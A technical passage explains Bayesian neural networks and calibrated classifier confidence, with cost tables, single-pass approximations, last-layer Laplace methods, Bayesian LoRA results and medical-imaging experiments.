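Some classifiers pass doubtful images to a person. If a wrong automatic label costs 50 times as much as a manual check, the team should accept the classifier's label only when the chance of error is below 1 in 50, which means a confidence above 98 per cent. The team should then tune for the share of images the classifier can label at the permitted error rate, and check calibration especially near 98 per cent.

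The validation set must be large enough to show which candidate is better. At 77 per cent accuracy, 5,000 images give a standard error of 0.6 points. Comparing two settings on the same images is more precise. If exactly one of the two is right on 2 per cent of the images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points. That is still larger than the 0.16 points that averaging added to IVON's accuracy on ImageNet. Cheng and colleagues advise choosing the inference method before tuning the temperature, and differences this small are a reason to follow that order.

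### What the tuned probabilities guarantee

Tuning finds the settings that score best on the validation images. On new images from the same source, the classifier's probabilities should be about as well calibrated as they were on the validation images. The team needs a third set of labelled images to measure this, because the best of several candidates tends to score better on the images used to select it than on new ones.

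Even then, calibration holds only on average. Suppose a classifier receives equal numbers of images from two hospitals, and its predictions at 90 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time in one and 85 per cent in the other. Overall, it is calibrated at that confidence level. If the second hospital starts to send 80 per cent of the images, those predictions are right only 87 per cent of the time, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

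New kinds of input can do more damage to accuracy and calibration. On questions like those in training, Cong and colleagues' Bayesian model had an accuracy of 83.1 per cent and an ECE of 0.076. On the college-level questions, its accuracy fell to 41.8 per cent and its ECE rose to 0.120. The ordinary model's ECE rose more, from 0.163 to 0.342, but the Bayesian model's calibration still got worse. A team therefore needs newly labelled data whenever the cameras, the sites or the mix of cases change.

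### The cost of a prediction

Each network in an average needs its own forward pass for every image. The table shows the effect for a ResNet-50 on a processor that can run one such network on 1,000 images a second. The network's 25.6 million weights take up about 0.1 gigabytes.

| Method | Passes per image | Time for a million images | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with temperature scaling | 1 | 17 minutes | 0.1 GB |
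| Ensemble of five | 5 | 83 minutes | 0.5 GB |
| 64 draws from a mean-field Gaussian | 64 | 18 hours | 0.2 GB |
| 64 networks saved by a sampler | 64 | 18 hours | 6.6 GB |

Running the passes in parallel shortens the wait for each answer but does not reduce the total computation.

An ensemble takes more training but fewer passes per image, so the better choice depends partly on how many images the classifier will process. Training five ResNet-50s instead of one would take about 960 extra GPU-hours at the speed of the IVON runs. Running 64 passes per image instead of the ensemble's five takes about 16 extra GPU-hours per million images. After roughly 60 million images, the ensemble has used less total computation.

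The simplest way to reduce computation is to average fewer draws, but this can make predictions worse. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so four draws give four times the random error of 64. The audio study found that four or fewer draws could do worse than the mean network, as happened with IVON on ImageNet. Four draws did beat the mean network on CIFAR-100, so a team should test this on its own images.

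Distillation moves the work from prediction to training. The team computes the averaged probabilities $\bar{p}_k(x)$ for many images and trains one "student" network to reproduce them by minimising

$$-\sum_k \bar{p}_k(x)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(k \mid x).$$

The student then needs a single pass. It learns the averaged probabilities but not how much the sampled networks disagreed, and it may be more confident than the average on kinds of images missing from its training data. The difference in confidence depends on the student and on those images, so the team has to measure it. A temperature-scaled ordinary network is the natural comparison, because it also takes one pass and needs no sampled networks.

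### Predicting in a single pass

Variance propagation, the method that Wieczorek and colleagues tested on IVON's ImageNet networks, replaces the repeated draws with one pass that tracks each signal's mean and variance. The difficult parts are the layers that are not linear. If the input to a ReLU unit has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the unit's average output is

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

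where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. This is above zero even when the mean network passes on zero. An earlier single-pass method, Streamlining, replaced each such function with a straight line at the mean, so its average signals stayed identical to the mean network's until the final layer.

Normalisation layers divide the signals by their spread. Wieczorek and colleagues use the expected spread, which includes the signals' uncertainty:

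$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = s^2(\mu) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{D}\right)\bar{v},$$

where $D$ is the number of signals, $s^2(\mu)$ is the spread of their means and $\bar{v}$ is their average variance. More uncertain signals therefore come out smaller. At the end, the method draws samples of the logits, which takes very little computation.

A prediction with variance propagation takes 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as an ordinary pass and uses roughly twice the memory. The benefit was small on ImageNet but larger for ViLT, a model that answers questions about photographs. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the temperature-scaled mean network could answer 2.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 10.5 per cent for four draws and 10.8 per cent for variance propagation.

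The results depend on the fitted correction factors. Across six benchmarks, using a single factor instead of a separate one for each layer reduced coverage at 1 per cent error from 28.7 to 26.4 per cent. The fitted factor at the logits was above 100 for one model and below 0.1 for another. The raw variances can therefore be badly wrong, and the corrected ones are better understood as a tuned uncertainty score than as the variance of the posterior.

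Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) built a similar method for ARM processors, the kind found in phones and small devices. They report that it ran up to 3,900 times faster than averaging 30 draws. Much of that speedup came from software, because they optimised the single-pass code but ran the draws in a general-purpose research library. On one processor, a ResNet-18 took 14.7 seconds per image with 30 draws and 0.158 seconds with the single pass. An optimised ordinary ResNet-18 took 0.013 seconds, so 30 optimised passes would take about 0.39 seconds, plus the time to draw the weights. Compared with that 0.39 seconds, the single pass is about two and a half times faster.

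Its accuracy also depended heavily on the task. On CIFAR-10 it reached 91.2 per cent, against 91.5 per cent for sampling. On CINIC-10, a harder dataset that includes shrunken ImageNet photographs, it reached only 63.9 per cent, against 81.5 per cent for sampling. Klein and colleagues suggest that treating every signal as Gaussian may become too crude as the task gets harder.

### Adding the Bayesian part after training

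A Laplace approximation leaves ordinary training untouched. Once the team has the trained weights $w^*$, it needs only one more pass through the training data to estimate the curvature $H$ of the posterior energy there. The usual linear approximation of the outputs near $w^*$ then gives the uncertainty of the logits:

$$f(x) \approx f_{w^*}(x) + J(x)\,(w - w^*), \qquad \text{covariance of the logits} = J(x)\,H^{-1}J(x)^\top.$$

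The matrix $J(x)$ contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every weight. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, it has 25.6 billion entries per image, which take up about 100 gigabytes.

Restricting the approximation to the last layer solves this problem. The slopes are then the 2,048 features that the rest of the network computes. The team can also draw many versions of the last layer while running the other layers only once. A last layer of this size needs about 2 million multiplications, compared with about 4 billion for the whole network, so 64 draws add about 3 per cent to the total.

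With two classes, it is easy to see what a last-layer approximation adds. If the difference between the logits has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the averaged probability is close to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu/s(x)}}, \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}.$$

This is temperature scaling with a separate divisor for each image. The divisor is about 1.1 for an image with $v = 0.5$ and about 2.1 for an image with $v = 9$. The predicted class stays the same, but the classifier becomes less confident about images whose features the training data did not cover well. The method cannot correct misleading features, because the earlier layers are fixed.

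Klein and colleagues measured how much is lost by making only the last layer Bayesian. They used variational inference instead of a Laplace approximation. The AUROC below is for detecting photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar.

| Dataset | Bayesian layers | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 91.5% | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last only | 92.5% | 0.890 |
| CINIC-10 | All | 81.5% | 0.862 |
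| CINIC-10 | Last only | 82.4% | 0.810 |

The last-layer version was slightly more accurate on both datasets. It was clearly worse at spotting unfamiliar images only on CINIC-10.

Each of these ResNet-18s began with 400 epochs of ordinary training, and the resulting weights became the starting means for the variational stage. Tuning that stage on CIFAR-10 still took 110 trial runs, so starting from trained weights does not remove the need for tuning.

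### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ is a $768 \times 768$ matrix, $B$ can be $768 \times 8$ and $A$ can be $8 \times 768$, so the correction has 12,288 weights instead of 589,824. Cong and colleagues' method, IVON-LoRA, uses IVON to fit a mean-field Gaussian over the weights in $A$ and $B$.

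Learning a Bayesian correction to a pretrained network avoids much of the difficulty of training from scratch. The network already has useful features, and a prior centred on zero for the correction favours staying near the pretrained model. Adapting two weight matrices in each layer of a 12-layer vision transformer also involves only about 295,000 random weights, compared with 86 million in the full network, so the KL term is much less likely to outweigh the labels.

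Cong and colleagues compared several methods on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The Laplace approximations start from a model fine-tuned with AdamW. BLoB is an earlier method based on Bayes by Backprop.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| Laplace, independent weights | 76.4% | 0.199 | 0.69 |
| Laplace, correlations within layers | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
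| BLoB, average of 10 draws | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA, mean only | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| IVON-LoRA, average of 10 draws | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |

IVON-LoRA was the most accurate, while BLoB and the better Laplace approximation had lower NLLs, so the choice again depends on the measure. Using the mean alone gives IVON-LoRA's full gain in accuracy with no extra computation per prediction. Drawing and updating weights took 1.5 of the roughly 170 milliseconds in a training step. After training, the method also sets the 10 per cent of correction weights with the highest variance to zero, which improved calibration.

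The AdamW model's NLL of 1.74 is very poor for a model that is right four times out of five, and indicates severe overconfidence. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single fitted number, might remove much of that overconfidence, but the comparison did not include it.

The audio study applied IVON to LoRA in the same way, and it needed heavy tempering. It set the data count to 10 million for about 8,100 training questions, so each question counted more than 1,200 times, which is equivalent to a temperature of about 0.0008. The paper recommends inflating the count for small datasets to stabilise training. Starting from a pretrained model makes Bayesian training easier, but it doesn't necessarily make $T = 1$ work.

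Both LoRA studies used language or audio models. The closest evidence for images comes from Wieczorek and colleagues, who fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and found that averaging still helped after temperature scaling. However, they adjusted all the model's weights and also inflated the data count.

### Tests on medical images

Slow predictions are less of a problem in medicine than in most other applications. If one pass through the network takes 10 milliseconds, 80 passes take 0.8 seconds, which is acceptable for a chest X-ray but not for a car's camera. Doctors can also review the images that a classifier is unsure about.

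In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) tested mean-field networks on three tasks, with 80 passes per prediction. The largest task used 56,542 chest X-rays labelled as COVID-19, other pneumonia or no finding. They added a term to the training loss that pushes correct predictions above 90 per cent confidence and wrong ones below it. They counted how many test predictions were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain.

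| Method on chest X-rays | Accuracy | Correct and certain, or wrong and uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field network | 95% | 43% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93% | 63% |
| Mean-field network with the added loss | 97% | 90% |

The plain Bayesian network was accurate, but its uncertainty did not reliably indicate which images a doctor should check. The added loss corrected this by training the network directly to make its uncertainty useful for that purpose, which Bayes' rule does not require.

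The team then tried two ways of adjusting the outputs. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.0056 to 0.0039. Their own method uses one divisor for confident predictions and another for the rest, and chooses both to match a target relation between confidence and uncertainty. It nearly halved the distance from that target but raised the ECE to 0.0100, so the stated probabilities became less reliable.

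The other two tasks had much less data. With 3,662 retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, the added loss raised accuracy from 80 to 81 per cent, and from 70 to 76 per cent with only a quarter of the training images. With 7,470 photographs of skin lesions, it raised accuracy from 81 to 85 per cent. After the final adjustment, the ECE was still 0.086 on the full retinal dataset and 0.075 on the skin images, many times higher than on the X-rays. The retinal test set had only 367 images, so accuracies measured on it have a standard error of about 2 points.

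These results are far from evidence of clinical benefit. Xu and colleagues ran every experiment with one random seed on existing public images. The three classes of X-ray came from different collections, so the network may have partly learned to recognise an image's source. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out such effects, and they do not present the accuracies as diagnostic performance. They also did not compare their networks with an ordinary temperature-scaled network, so the experiments do not show that a distribution over weights was necessary.

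In early 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no publicised industrial deployment of Bayesian neural networks. The medical tests and the measurements on ARM processors come closer to practical use than the benchmarks of that time, but neither put a Bayesian classifier into routine service. Companies may run such classifiers without publicising it.
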